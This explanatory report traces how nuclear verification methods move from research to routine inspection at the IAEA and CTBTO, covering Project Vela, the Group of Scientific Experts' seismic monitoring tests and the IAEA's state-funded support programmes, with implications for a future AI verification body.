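# How new verification technology is funded, field-tested and adopted, and what an AI verification body would need

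## The stages between an idea and routine inspection

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states comply with an agreement. It relies on technical methods such as seismometers, cameras, seals and chemical analysis, and it needs new ones as the activities it checks change. A new method has to work at a real site, its results have to hold up when disputed, and states have to let inspectors use it. Much of the experience with introducing new methods comes from two organisations in Vienna, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). A body that verified agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to introduce methods that meet these requirements.

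The swipe sample is one of the simplest methods in use. An inspector wipes a clean cloth over a surface in a nuclear facility, and a laboratory analyses the particles that stick to it. This is a form of environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil, plants or water and analysing them for traces of nuclear activity. Kuhn and Fischer's *Environmental Sampling Information* starts from the premise that every nuclear process releases small amounts of its material, however leak-tight the plant.

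The inspector carries a sealed kit and opens it only at the chosen spot. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* (last updated in 2017) lists the contents as two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and some zip-lock bags. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a team of at least two people, a collector and an assistant. The collector handles the swipes, and the assistant touches them only to swipe the team's own hands and clothing before they go in. This lets the laboratory later tell whether the team brought in the traces it finds.

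Each cloth goes into its own plastic bag, and the bags and paperwork go into a larger one, which staff carry or ship to the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria. According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*, technicians there screen the cloth for radioactivity and replace the name of its place of origin with a code. The IAEA then divides the samples between its own laboratory and 16 others around the world. Their instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium and measure the proportions of its isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in weight. In uranium, these proportions show whether someone has enriched it. Analysts compare the result with what the state has declared. A group of inspectors and other specialists then considers the result alongside everything else the IAEA knows about that state, and the findings go into a yearly report.

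Before the IAEA could use such a result as evidence, it needed a laboratory clean enough that stray dust would not cause a false alarm. The one at Seibersdorf opened in December 1995, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA also needed a procedure, staff trained in it, and a legal right to enter the place and take the sample. The inspected state had to accept that a speck of enriched uranium came from its own facility and not from the inspector's sleeve or another sample. Partly for this reason, the IAEA mixes blind quality-control samples with the real ones it sends out, so that it can detect a laboratory that measures badly.

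### Who takes part

The IAEA, founded in 1957, applies safeguards, which are measures to verify that states use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors have worked in the field since 1962, and by its count 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

The CTBTO's task is to verify a ban on all nuclear explosions. It runs a worldwide monitoring network, and 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified when the CTBTO (2025) announced its latest large exercise. It cannot yet carry out on-site inspections, in which a team would search up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence of an explosion. Those must wait until the treaty takes effect, which requires all 44 listed states to ratify it, and nine have not.

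An AI verification body would check whether states were keeping to an agreement on AI. Much of its work would probably be compute verification, which means checking how AI chips and data centres are being used, to confirm that states are observing limits on AI development. No such body appears to exist as of December 2026.

A verification body's secretariat is its permanent staff, including the inspectors and analysts, and it works out what they need. The member states govern the body. In the IAEA, a group of them called the Board of Governors decides safeguards policy between the yearly General Conferences. In the CTBTO, an Executive Council would have to approve each request for an inspection.

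A state keeps some rights when it gives inspectors access. The Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that widens the IAEA's access, sets out many of them (reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A state has three months to reject a proposed inspector. State officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them. The state may also ask for "managed access", meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help someone build a weapon.

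Nuclear Engineering International reported that in the late 1990s the IAEA had no research and development resources of its own and depended mainly on national support programmes, through which governments develop equipment for it. The arrangement continues. In a statement on the safeguards conclusions for 2025, the EU told the IAEA's Board that the European Commission and EU member states support safeguards through such programmes.

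One government can hold several of these roles at once. Germany's support programme developed a portable radiation analyser for the IAEA, and Germany has had an additional protocol in force on its own territory since 2004. Such a supplier knows what an operator will tolerate, which helps it design the instrument. It also knows the instrument's weaknesses, which is one reason the IAEA wants outsiders to examine equipment before inspectors depend on it.

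### Six stages

The path from an idea to an inspector's ordinary work has six stages, each with its own end point.

| Stage | The work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | The secretariat describes something inspectors have to find out and cannot, or cannot find out cheaply enough | A written requirement that someone agrees to fund |
| Research | Scientists look for a trace or signal that would answer the question | Evidence that the signal exists and that instruments can measure it |
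| Prototype | Engineers build a device, or specialists write a procedure, around the measurement | A version that people other than its makers can operate |
| Field trial | Inspectors and developers test the method at a real site, with the host's consent | Results that justify asking for approval |
| Authorisation | The secretariat checks the method, and states decide whether to accept it | Permission for inspectors to use it |
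| Routine use | Inspectors apply the method as part of their normal work | Retirement or replacement |

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) divides the path for equipment more finely, into nine steps from requirements to decommissioning. Manufacture and delivery each have their own step because an attacker could tamper with a device during either. The paper also describes considerable back-and-forth between testing and design. Testers try prototypes at operating facilities to learn how usable they are, how much they disrupt the plant and what concerns the operator has, and the designers then revise them.

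Some methods skip the early stages. The IAEA replaced the portable analyser that its inspectors had carried for about 15 years with two instruments. One was the German instrument, which weighed 680 grams with its battery, and the other was a commercial product that the IAEA only tested and evaluated. In the same period, inspectors still used analogue video while three digital camera systems, from France, Germany and the United States, were in field trials.

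The later stages take longer than developers expect. *Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA* (1983), a survey of experience in the United States support programme, found that bringing new equipment into routine use had often taken "a surprisingly long time". The most helpful steps were a successful field trial involving all the interested parties and technical support while the IAEA was buying the equipment. The survey covers only one sponsor's experience and is four decades old, but Haddal and colleagues also wrote in 2017 that authorisation can take several years and that safeguards equipment does not keep pace with industry.

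### Technical and political approval

Authorisation involves two decisions, taken by different people. Technical approval means the method works and its data can be trusted. Political approval means states accept its use.

The IAEA divides technical approval of equipment into two steps. The first, validation, confirms that an instrument has the features its design calls for and operates safely and securely. If engineers combine several validated components, they have to validate the combination as well. The second step, which the IAEA calls "equipment authorization", confirms that the instrument does its job in safeguards, so that inspectors can use its results in verification. According to Haddal and colleagues, reviewers look at whether the instrument meets users' requirements, how reliable and how vulnerable it is, whether it has proper documentation, and what training inspectors will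 need. Systems that run unattended also undergo a test at headquarters, typically for 90 days, which is about as long as they must run between inspectors' visits.

A new inspection technique needs political approval as well as evidence that it works. The Model Additional Protocol names several techniques that inspectors may use, including environmental sampling. The same clause allows others only if they have been shown to be technically feasible, the states on the IAEA's Board of Governors have agreed to their use, and the IAEA has consulted the state concerned.

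Environmental sampling shows that a method can have one of the two approvals without the other. The protocol distinguishes sampling at a specific location from wide-area sampling, which covers a set of locations to draw conclusions about a whole region. The definitions of both list air, water, vegetation, soil and smears as the materials to be collected. Yet the IAEA may not seek access for wide-area sampling until the Board has approved both its use and the procedures for it. The 2022 glossary repeats this condition.

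States took time to agree even after they favoured the general idea. The IAEA's Board had endorsed the general direction of Programme 93+2, the agency's effort from 1993 to develop and test stronger safeguards, according to a 1997 IAEA report to its General Conference. Some of the programme's measures could go ahead under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. The IAEA reported in 1996 that its Director General had put a draft protocol for these to the Board in December 1995. The Board approved the model text about 17 months later, in May 1997, according to the IAEA.

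Each state then had to accept the protocol separately. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states, and another 12 had signed without bringing it into force. The United States signed in 1998 and brought its protocol into force in 2009. Iran signed in 2003 but has not brought its protocol into force. The secretariat can authorise a camera once for use in many countries, but the legal right to use a method may have to be obtained from each state. Unattended instruments, for example, may send data to the IAEA remotely only where the state has agreed.

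### Field trials and integrated field exercises

A field trial tests whether one method works at a real site. An integrated field exercise is a rehearsal of a whole inspection, based on an invented scenario, to test whether the methods, people, logistics and rules work together.

CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* describes a field test planned for early 2026 as part of the preparations for Namibia. It would test the communications equipment linking teams in the field, their base and a support centre in Vienna. The technicians needed to know whether the equipment would work in that terrain, and they could find out without a suspected explosion, a search plan or a full inspection team.

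Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gives the exercise's dates as 10 October to 20 November and reports that it involved about 250 international experts and some 150 tonnes of equipment. States nominated people to act as inspectors, and external evaluators also took part. The teams began by searching about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted, Hartman reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

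A detector that performs well in a trial may still be of little use in an exercise because it arrives late, the team sends it to the wrong valley, or inspectors and hosts disagree about where it may go. It is better to learn in a trial that a detector fails in the heat, since a failure during an exercise spoils the rehearsal for everyone waiting for its data. Exercises matter more to the CTBTO than to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors can learn from routine work at real facilities, but the CTBTO cannot carry out inspections until the treaty enters into force, so it can only rehearse them.

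### Why methods stall

Money can run out at any stage, but a shortage matters most at the start. The IAEA has depended on national programmes for research, so a need that no government wants to fund may never get beyond a written requirement. Later costs are easier to overlook, but the 1983 survey's point about support during procurement suggests that a finished prototype can still fail when the IAEA tries to buy it in quantity.

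A method can also lack a host for testing. A field trial requires a working facility whose operator will accept visitors and an unfamiliar instrument near the process. An exercise requires far more from the host country, which has to provide a large search area and help with security and medical cover.

Sometimes the obstacle is legal. The CTBTO has trained inspectors and shipped tonnes of equipment across the world, but better engineering cannot bring its on-site inspections into routine use while the test-ban treaty still lacks nine required ratifications.

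Lack of trust is harder to fix because both the inspected state and the verification body need assurance. The state has to believe that an instrument collects only what the agreement allows, and the body has to believe data from a device that may sit for months in a building belonging to the party under inspection. Haddal and colleagues point out that most owners of digital equipment control access to it while it is in use, whereas safeguards equipment operates on someone else's premises. The IAEA therefore has an independent group look for vulnerabilities, working through a different support programme from the one that developed the device. Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after every modification. These checks make the data more credible, but they also add to the years before authorisation, and by then the device may lack the protection it needs against newer attacks.

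## Test-ban monitoring research before there was a treaty, 1959 to 1996

Research on verifying a nuclear test ban began decades before a verification body existed to request it. The United States started a large programme, Project Vela, in 1959. An international group of seismologists ran its first worldwide test of a monitoring system in 1984, and states did not finish negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996.

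### The dispute over underground tests

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device under the Nevada Test Site in a test named Rainier. It was the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products stayed fully contained. Distant instruments can detect explosions in the air from their debris and sound waves, but outsiders could detect a test like Rainier only from its seismic waves.

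*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later international work, recounts how poorly officials understood those waves. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismographs had detected Rainier only up to 400 kilometres away. After seismologists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres based on a recording from Alaska, but that recording contained many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours.

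In July 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to study whether states could verify a test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The network would have correctly identified 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviet Union put the number of these unexplained events at 20 a year and the United States at 100, so they also disagreed widely about how many inspections a ban would require.

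American underground tests later in 1958 indicated that the network would perform worse than the experts had estimated. A US panel led by the scientist Lloyd Berkner then looked for ways to make up the shortfall. By 1959, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*, political aims were plainly influencing the scientific arguments on both sides.

### Project Vela

The US Department of Defense began its Vela research programme on 2 September 1959 in response to the Berkner panel's report, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The department funded the programme through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Vela Uniform was the seismological part, and other parts included satellites and research on tunnelling. Vela's goals were to detect smaller explosions, find reliable ways of identifying them and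 develop techniques for on-site inspection. The CTBTO did not rehearse on-site inspection on a large scale until 2008.

Seismology alone cost $202 million before 1970, not adjusted for inflation. Large sums went into arrays, groups of seismometers whose combined signals make weak events easier to detect. ARPA's yearly budget for seismic research and arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million by 1982. The budget totaled $262 million from 1970 to 1987. Universities received about $6 million of it a year until 1983.

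Vela also paid for a worldwide network that gave observatories identical, calibrated seismographs. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes how several groups of seismologists had set up their own stations earlier in the century, more or less independently. The new seismographs all responded to ground motion in the same way, so scientists could directly compare recordings from different continents. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the Department of Defense funded the network and the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, installed it.

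The instruments were installed quickly. *Seismograph diplomacy* dates the first to 1961 and counts 52 systems by 1962 and 75 stations by 1964. The United States presented them to the host countries as a gift to basic seismology and did not disclose their full surveillance purpose. A verification body could hardly hide the full purpose of its equipment from the states it inspects.

At its peak in the early 1970s, the network had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, which traces global seismology "on an industrial scale" to Vela. Besides monitoring tests, seismologists used the recordings to map where earthquakes occur and which way faults slip, and the results became important evidence for plate tectonics. But the network had no stations in most communist countries, so Western scientists had to study Soviet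 tests from a distance.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Detecting a seismic event is easier than identifying its cause. One of the most useful ways to distinguish explosions from earthquakes is to compare two measures of the event's size. Body-wave magnitude comes from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude comes from slower, longer waves along its surface. An explosion pushes outward from a small space in a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault over a much larger area, and the surface waves are usually stronger for the same body-wave magnitude.

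Suppose an earthquake and an explosion both have a body-wave magnitude of 5.0. The earthquake might have a surface-wave magnitude of about 5.0 and the explosion about 4.0. Each whole unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves would be about a tenth as large as the earthquake's. An analyst who saw only the body waves could not tell the two events apart by magnitude, but the explosion's weaker surface waves would make it suspicious.

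The method works less well for small explosions because their surface waves may be too weak to measure above the ground's constant background motion. The designers of the worldwide network therefore tuned its instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events.

By the end of Vela's first decade, seismologists had a fair idea of what monitoring could achieve. Console describes a 1969 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. They concluded that stations anywhere in the world could easily detect explosions of 10 kilotons or more, and could detect those of 1 to 10 kilotons in most regions. Explosions below 1 kiloton were difficult to detect, particularly if the tester muffled them. They thought a global network would need about 50 to 100 high-quality stations.

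### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments had kept sending experts to occasional meetings in Geneva. After the last meeting, in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson of the Swedish defence research establishment concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system, and they wanted a standing group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

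The Group had to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events, which meant choosing a global network of stations, working out how they would send their data, and designing centres to process it. Experts from 27 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain but not France or China, took part in its first four sessions. In its first report, in March 1978, the Group proposed more than 50 stations and a set of international data centres.

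The conference renewed the mandate in 1979, although no treaty was close. The Group could work without one because it dealt with technical design and adopted its reports by consensus, but it could not avoid politics entirely. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations considered the Group's work "organically linked" to progress on a treaty. Others replied that such matters were outside the Group's scientific responsibilities.

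The Group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was mainly waveforms, the recordings of the ground motion, which an analyst could request for events of particular interest. Waveforms contain far more information, but they were much too large to send over the telex lines of the 1970s. The Group therefore began with Level I, and in 1980 and 1981 it tested the communications on a small scale.

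### The 1984 test

The first full test covered data from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries took part, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). They sent Level I data to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington over the World Meteorological Organization's weather data network. The Group had also planned a centre in Lima, but there was too little time to prepare it and the lines to Peru could not carry the traffic.

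About a quarter of the data never reached any centre. On average, at least one centre received 89 per cent of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere, but only 44 per cent from those in the southern hemisphere. Stations were scarce in Africa, South America and the Pacific, so each loss of data there mattered more. The Group had allowed two weeks to establish reliable communications and afterwards recommended at least six.

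Much of the trouble came from clerical work. Most stations still measured signals from analogue recordings, and in many countries operators typed the messages by hand. Nearly half the messages that reached the centres contained an irregularity, and staff spent hours correcting them before a computer could process the data. One message arrived 24 times. Staff at the Scott Base station in Antarctica also had to deal with 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test.

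From 27 October to the end of the test, the Moscow centre listed 415 seismic events, the Stockholm centre 761 and the Washington centre 757. Stockholm and Washington each found about 80 per cent of the events on the other's list, while Moscow found fewer than half of the events on either of their lists. The centres had received different data and applied different criteria, and Moscow's program needed reports from more stations before it could locate an event reliably. Agreement improved in the last two weeks, once the centres had time to compare their lists.

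The test also showed how far the system was from identifying explosions. Stockholm could calculate both magnitudes for no more than 20 per cent of events with a body-wave magnitude above 4.5. Depth can also rule out an explosion, since nobody can explode a bomb tens of kilometres underground, but for as many as 75 per cent of events the error in the estimated depth was larger than the estimate itself. The results were poor partly because the Group had to use whatever stations governments offered. It had designed the test to try out procedures and warned against using the results to judge how small an event the system could detect.

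### The 1991 test

For its second test the Group added waveforms, faster communications and a fourth data centre, in Canberra. It ran short trials before the main phase, which took place between 22 April and 9 June 1991. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days. Twelve of the stations were arrays.

Communications had improved a great deal. Fewer than 2 per cent of about 36,000 messages contained format errors, although this count may not be strictly comparable with the 1984 count. Satellite and fibre-optic links connected the data centres, which received more than 80,000 waveform segments. The waveforms considerably improved the event lists, especially the depth estimates. The weather network handled the larger volumes only moderately well, but it was the only route available to several countries.

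About 20 per cent of the detections arrived after the deadline. Final bulletins were due after seven days but generally came out a day or two late, and a few were more than two weeks late. More than half of the reported signals could not be linked to any event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the system recorded many European quarry blasts while large parts of Africa and South America had little coverage.

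The centres still disagreed, and only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four. They compared results daily, but this had not made up for the differences in their analysis, which undermined the case for running several centres in parallel. Governments had seen political advantages in having more than one, since neither superpower then had to rely on a centre in the other's capital, but participants received four different bulletins for each day.

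In 1992 the Group decided that a future system should have only one international data centre. Its other conclusions included more automatic analysis, better use of national networks and a more even spread of high-quality stations, especially arrays (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). By then the Group had worked for 16 years without examining how well its data could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In 1991 it had acknowledged this gap and said the question was crucial to states monitoring a ban.

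### The third test becomes the treaty's network

The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, while the Conference on Disarmament was negotiating the treaty. Its single data centre was in Arlington, Virginia. By August 1996, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations in 49 countries had taken part. Other countries contributed in different ways, such as by supplying data from their national networks, which brought the number of participating countries to 60. Primary stations formed the core of the network, and auxiliary stations supplied recordings on request when more detail was needed about an event.

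This time the centre operated continuously, with only minor interruptions, and published a daily bulletin. The Group concluded that one centre could handle the volume of seismic data expected under the treaty, and trials showed that it could also take in other kinds of data.

Several weaknesses remained after 18 months. The network could detect and locate events much better in some regions than in others. The centre needed better data security and more backup equipment. The Internet had worked well for collecting data from auxiliary stations, but the Group doubted that it would be secure and reliable enough for a treaty. The Group also wanted better estimates of depth and surface-wave magnitude, the two measurements that had caused trouble in 1984.

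The draft treaty's seismic network grew out of the test network and the negotiators' discussions. *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995) describes preparations for a meeting that November at which the Group was to recommend the auxiliary stations. In August 1996 the test network included 32 of the 50 primary stations planned for the treaty and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones. The auxiliary share was low because many of the test's auxiliary stations were in North America, Europe and Australia, where they were easy to obtain. The negotiators' experts cut the number in those regions and chose sites elsewhere.

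The Group then began to turn its experiment into the permanent network. It stopped using test stations that were not in the treaty's plan and encouraged countries with planned stations to join. It also recommended that the test continue until at least the end of 1996, or until the treaty's Preparatory Commission took over the work and its funding (Conference on Disarmament, *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session*, 1996). If the test had ended sooner, the data centre might have closed before its successor was ready.

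In the end the test lasted five years. The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000, according to North and Stead. By then the Arlington centre had received data from more than 200 facilities, including stations that listen for explosions in the oceans and the atmosphere and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. The centre's software moved to Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002, according to Console. Some of the staff and experts moved too. Svein Mykkeltveit, who had led the planning of the third test, worked on verification in the Preparatory Commission from 1997 to 2019, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute.

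The Arlington centre had grown out of ARPA's research. The National Research Council traces it to the Center for Seismic Studies, whose computer facilities ARPA paid for in the 1980s. But developing the centre took money and attention away from basic science, and university involvement fell. From 1991 to 1996 a separate Air Force programme supported university research, but its funding was so unstable that many leading seismologists stayed away. In 1997, the first budget year after the treaty opened for signature, the US defence budget included $20.3 million for developing the international data centre and $8.8 million for outside research. The Council considered the research figure a major decrease.

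### Whether research made the treaty possible

*Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* credits the Vela research with supplying the technical basis for all US test-ban negotiations. The negotiating record gives this some support. The mandate for the treaty talks, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, required negotiators to take the Group's work into account. The negotiators' seismic network also drew directly on the Group's third test.

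The timing had other causes, which better seismometers would not have removed. The talks' first chair, Miguel Marín Bosch, tried to finish before a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April and May 1995. According to the Acronym Institute, France and China in particular prevented this. China wanted to continue testing, and France wanted to keep the option open until it elected a new president in May 1995.

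The basic design was also much older than the treaty. Ringdal (1987) points out that the experts at Geneva in 1958 had already envisaged a global network of sensitive stations, the use of arrays and an efficient international exchange of data. This suggests that a lack of agreement between governments delayed adoption of the technology for almost four decades.

If governments had agreed on a treaty in 1984, the network designed on paper would in practice have lost a quarter of its data, and its three centres would have listed different events. Even that might have been good enough, depending on how small an explosion governments insisted on detecting. Seismologists thought in 1969 that they could detect large tests anywhere, so a government that worried mainly about those could have accepted a ban much earlier than one that worried about muffled explosions below a kiloton. Research could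 show how well a network would perform, but governments had to decide how well it needed to perform.

Governments apparently did not wait for every monitoring technology to mature before agreeing on the treaty. They included networks for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material alongside the seismic one, though Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four, largely because of the Group's work. Politics therefore probably decided the treaty's timing, while the earlier research affected how much of it states could monitor from the start. When the negotiations ended, nearly two-thirds of the planned primary seismic stations were already sending data to a working centre.

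## How states fund and carry out the IAEA's research, 1969 to 2026

When the United States began Project Vela in 1959, there was no test-ban organisation to do the research. The IAEA was already 12 years old when its safeguards research programme began in 1969, but it still relies heavily on national support programmes (formally Member State Support Programmes). Through these, governments give it money, experts, equipment or research for safeguards, in addition to their regular dues.

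### Why the IAEA has no research budget

Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) that the agency "has no dedicated budget for research and development". It also had no specialised facilities of its own for training new inspectors or trying out new techniques in the field. The lack of facilities would be harder to fix with money, because engineers have to test an instrument for checking spent reactor fuel, for example, on real spent fuel, which belongs to states and their power companies.

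The IAEA does some development itself. Its 2020 programme includes in-house tasks, which staff carry out with money from the regular budget, the dues that every member must pay. But that budget is also the only source of money for inspectors' fieldwork and travel, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, a document addressed to potential donors. The department relies increasingly on outside support to buy equipment, develop software, improve measurements and train staff. Some of this is hardly research, since inspectors need working equipment and training every year, whether or not anyone is developing a new method.

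Budget policy helps to explain how this happened. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article republished by nuclear-news, describes the role of the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the major, mostly Western, contributors to international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to press for "zero real growth" across the United Nations system, meaning budgets could rise only with inflation. Later it pressed for "zero nominal growth", meaning they could not rise at all. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, a frozen budget buys about 18 per cent less after ten years.

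The IAEA's workload grew in the meantime as it gained members and took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran. Some governments insisted on low budgets whatever the work cost, then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. These voluntary payments on top of dues are called extrabudgetary funds.

The article is a plea for better funding, and budget restraint is probably only part of the explanation. Several members already had nuclear laboratories with specialised staff and radioactive material to work on. Building similar laboratories in Vienna would have been expensive even for a well-funded agency.

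### The support programmes

The United States set up its support programme in the 1970s and the United Kingdom followed in 1981. There were 21 programmes in January 2020 and 22 two years later. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 24, which belong to 23 states and the European Commission. China, Russia and the United States all have one. South Africa has the only programme in Africa, and Argentina and Brazil have the only two in Latin America.

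The IAEA asks these partners for five kinds of support:

- money
- research and development, including studies and tests of new ideas
- equipment and materials, such as the reference samples that laboratories use to check their measurements
- experts who work for the IAEA
- collaboration, which includes workshops and access to nuclear facilities for testing and training

Between July 2024 and June 2025 the support programmes contributed to 281 tasks in 28 technical areas, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). More than 60 active tasks concerned training. The department ran 78 staff courses during the year, counting repeats, and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at members' nuclear facilities. Inspectors have to learn to measure spent fuel at a real facility, so a country that opens its plant for a week may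 contribute something the IAEA could not buy.

Governments also pay for experts to work at the IAEA. Some are called "cost-free experts" because the IAEA does not pay for them. Others are junior professional officers, who are earlier in their careers, or temporary consultants. A loaned specialist can work beside the inspectors who will use a new instrument or program, and may notice practical problems that a distant laboratory would miss.

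But these posts are temporary, and experts take their knowledge with them when they go home. The IAEA says it wants outside help with preserving knowledge when staff leave. It has also begun to use donors' money to recruit more widely. In 2024 it launched a scheme called TechTrack, and it is seeking support to create up to 20 junior professional posts under it. By mid-2025 people of more than 100 nationalities had applied, a much larger group than a government can choose from when it lends one of its own specialists.

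### How the IAEA decides what to ask for

Three planning documents connect the department's general aims with the work that it asks states to do.

| Document | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Plan | The department's own staff | Objectives and large projects |
| Resource Mobilization Priorities | Governments and other possible partners | Capabilities that the IAEA needs and expects to require outside help to obtain |
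| Development and Implementation Support Programme | The people who run support programmes, and other partners | Detailed technical plans for two years |

The middle document began as the Research and Development Plan, which the department used from 2012. In 2022 the IAEA renamed it *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification: Resource Mobilization Priorities*, explaining that it increasingly needed more from its partners than research and development. The new name fits how the IAEA uses voluntary support, which now pays for a good deal of upkeep as well as new ideas.

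To prepare the January 2026 edition, the department asked each of its divisions what it would need to meet its objectives. It also drew on a workshop about uses of AI in nuclear verification, held in January 2025. Section heads and directors then ranked the proposed capabilities by five criteria:

- how much the capability would improve the IAEA's ability to detect violations and its confidence in its findings
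- how much time, money or duplicated work it would save
- whether the benefits would justify the cost
- how serious a problem it would solve, and what might happen without it
- how soon the department needs it

The department's senior leaders reviewed the result. The final list has about 80 capabilities, and the IAEA marks 17 as top priorities. One is determining the age of uranium and plutonium particles in environmental samples, which could help show when someone processed the material. Others concern safeguards for small reactors, reactors on ships and enrichment plants. The IAEA also wants to track casks of nuclear material in transit without sending an inspector along.

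The list describes results and leaves the choice of method to the partners. One entry is the ability to detect highly enriched uranium as it is being produced at a plant declared to make only low-enriched uranium. A laboratory might propose a radiation detector on a pipe, a new way of analysing existing data or something the IAEA has not considered. The department also thinks that reporting progress towards a capability is more meaningful than counting fulfilled requests.

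The two-year programme is much more specific. The 2020–2021 edition has 255 pages and contains 25 projects, on subjects from satellite imagery to the damaged reactors at Fukushima. The next edition, the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022—2023* (2022), adds a plan for occupational health and radiation safety, for a total of 26. Both editions report on the previous two years. The 2020–2021 edition gives each planned output a status, such as "achieved", "on hold" or "cancelled", so donors can see what became of earlier plans before they support new ones.

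A 2024–2025 edition followed. In August 2025, the IAEA reported that it and its partners had made significant progress towards that edition's planned outputs and that it had met 41 times with 22 support programmes over the year to review current and proposed work. The 2026–2027 edition is the counterpart to the priorities the IAEA published in January 2026.

### How a task proceeds

A task begins when someone in the safeguards department writes a proposal asking for a state's support. Once the department approves it, a small coordination team sends it to the support programmes that might be able to help. Each programme has a coordinator who deals with the IAEA. Each state may accept or decline the proposal.

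If the state accepts, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the support programme appoints a point of contact to oversee the work. They hold an opening meeting and agree on a plan. A national laboratory or a loaned expert may then do the work, or it may consist of giving the IAEA access to a facility.

During the work, the two representatives write status reports. The department meets each support programme once or twice a year to review its tasks, and all the coordinators meet IAEA staff every two years to discuss the programme as a whole. A shared database called SPRICS holds the proposals, the states' decisions and the details of each task, so a new task officer does not have to reconstruct a task's history from old correspondence.

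At the end of a task, the task officer writes a report on the results, the lessons learned and how the department is applying them. This gives the IAEA a reason to ask whether anyone is using what the state has paid for. The IAEA treats a task as complete only when everyone involved agrees that it is.

A task can be completed without giving inspectors a new tool. A task meant to find out whether an idea works can succeed by showing that it does not. The IAEA still has to validate and authorise a working prototype. One method may therefore need several tasks with different states to study it, build a device, test it at a real site and maintain it.

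In mid-2025 the IAEA had state-supported projects at most of these stages. Several support programmes were using computer simulations to assess muon imaging, which uses particles produced by cosmic rays to look through thick layers of material, as a way to safeguard underground repositories. The United States had handed over an unattended system that measures the enrichment of uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants. A curtain of laser light that detects anyone entering a storage area was already working at five facilities in four countries, and the European Commission was helping to redesign its hardware and software.

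### Sampling uranium gas and checking spent fuel

Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Inspectors sample it to check that the plant is enriching uranium only to the level the state has declared. The compound reacts with moisture in the air to produce hydrogen fluoride, which is toxic and corrosive, so the samples are awkward to send to a laboratory abroad.

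Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear facilities since the early 1990s through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC developed a different way to take the sample, called the ABACC-Cristallini method. The gas passes over pellets of alumina, a ceramic, and the uranium stays on the pellets as a solid compound that is far less reactive than the gas. A laboratory can later wash the uranium off and measure its isotopes.

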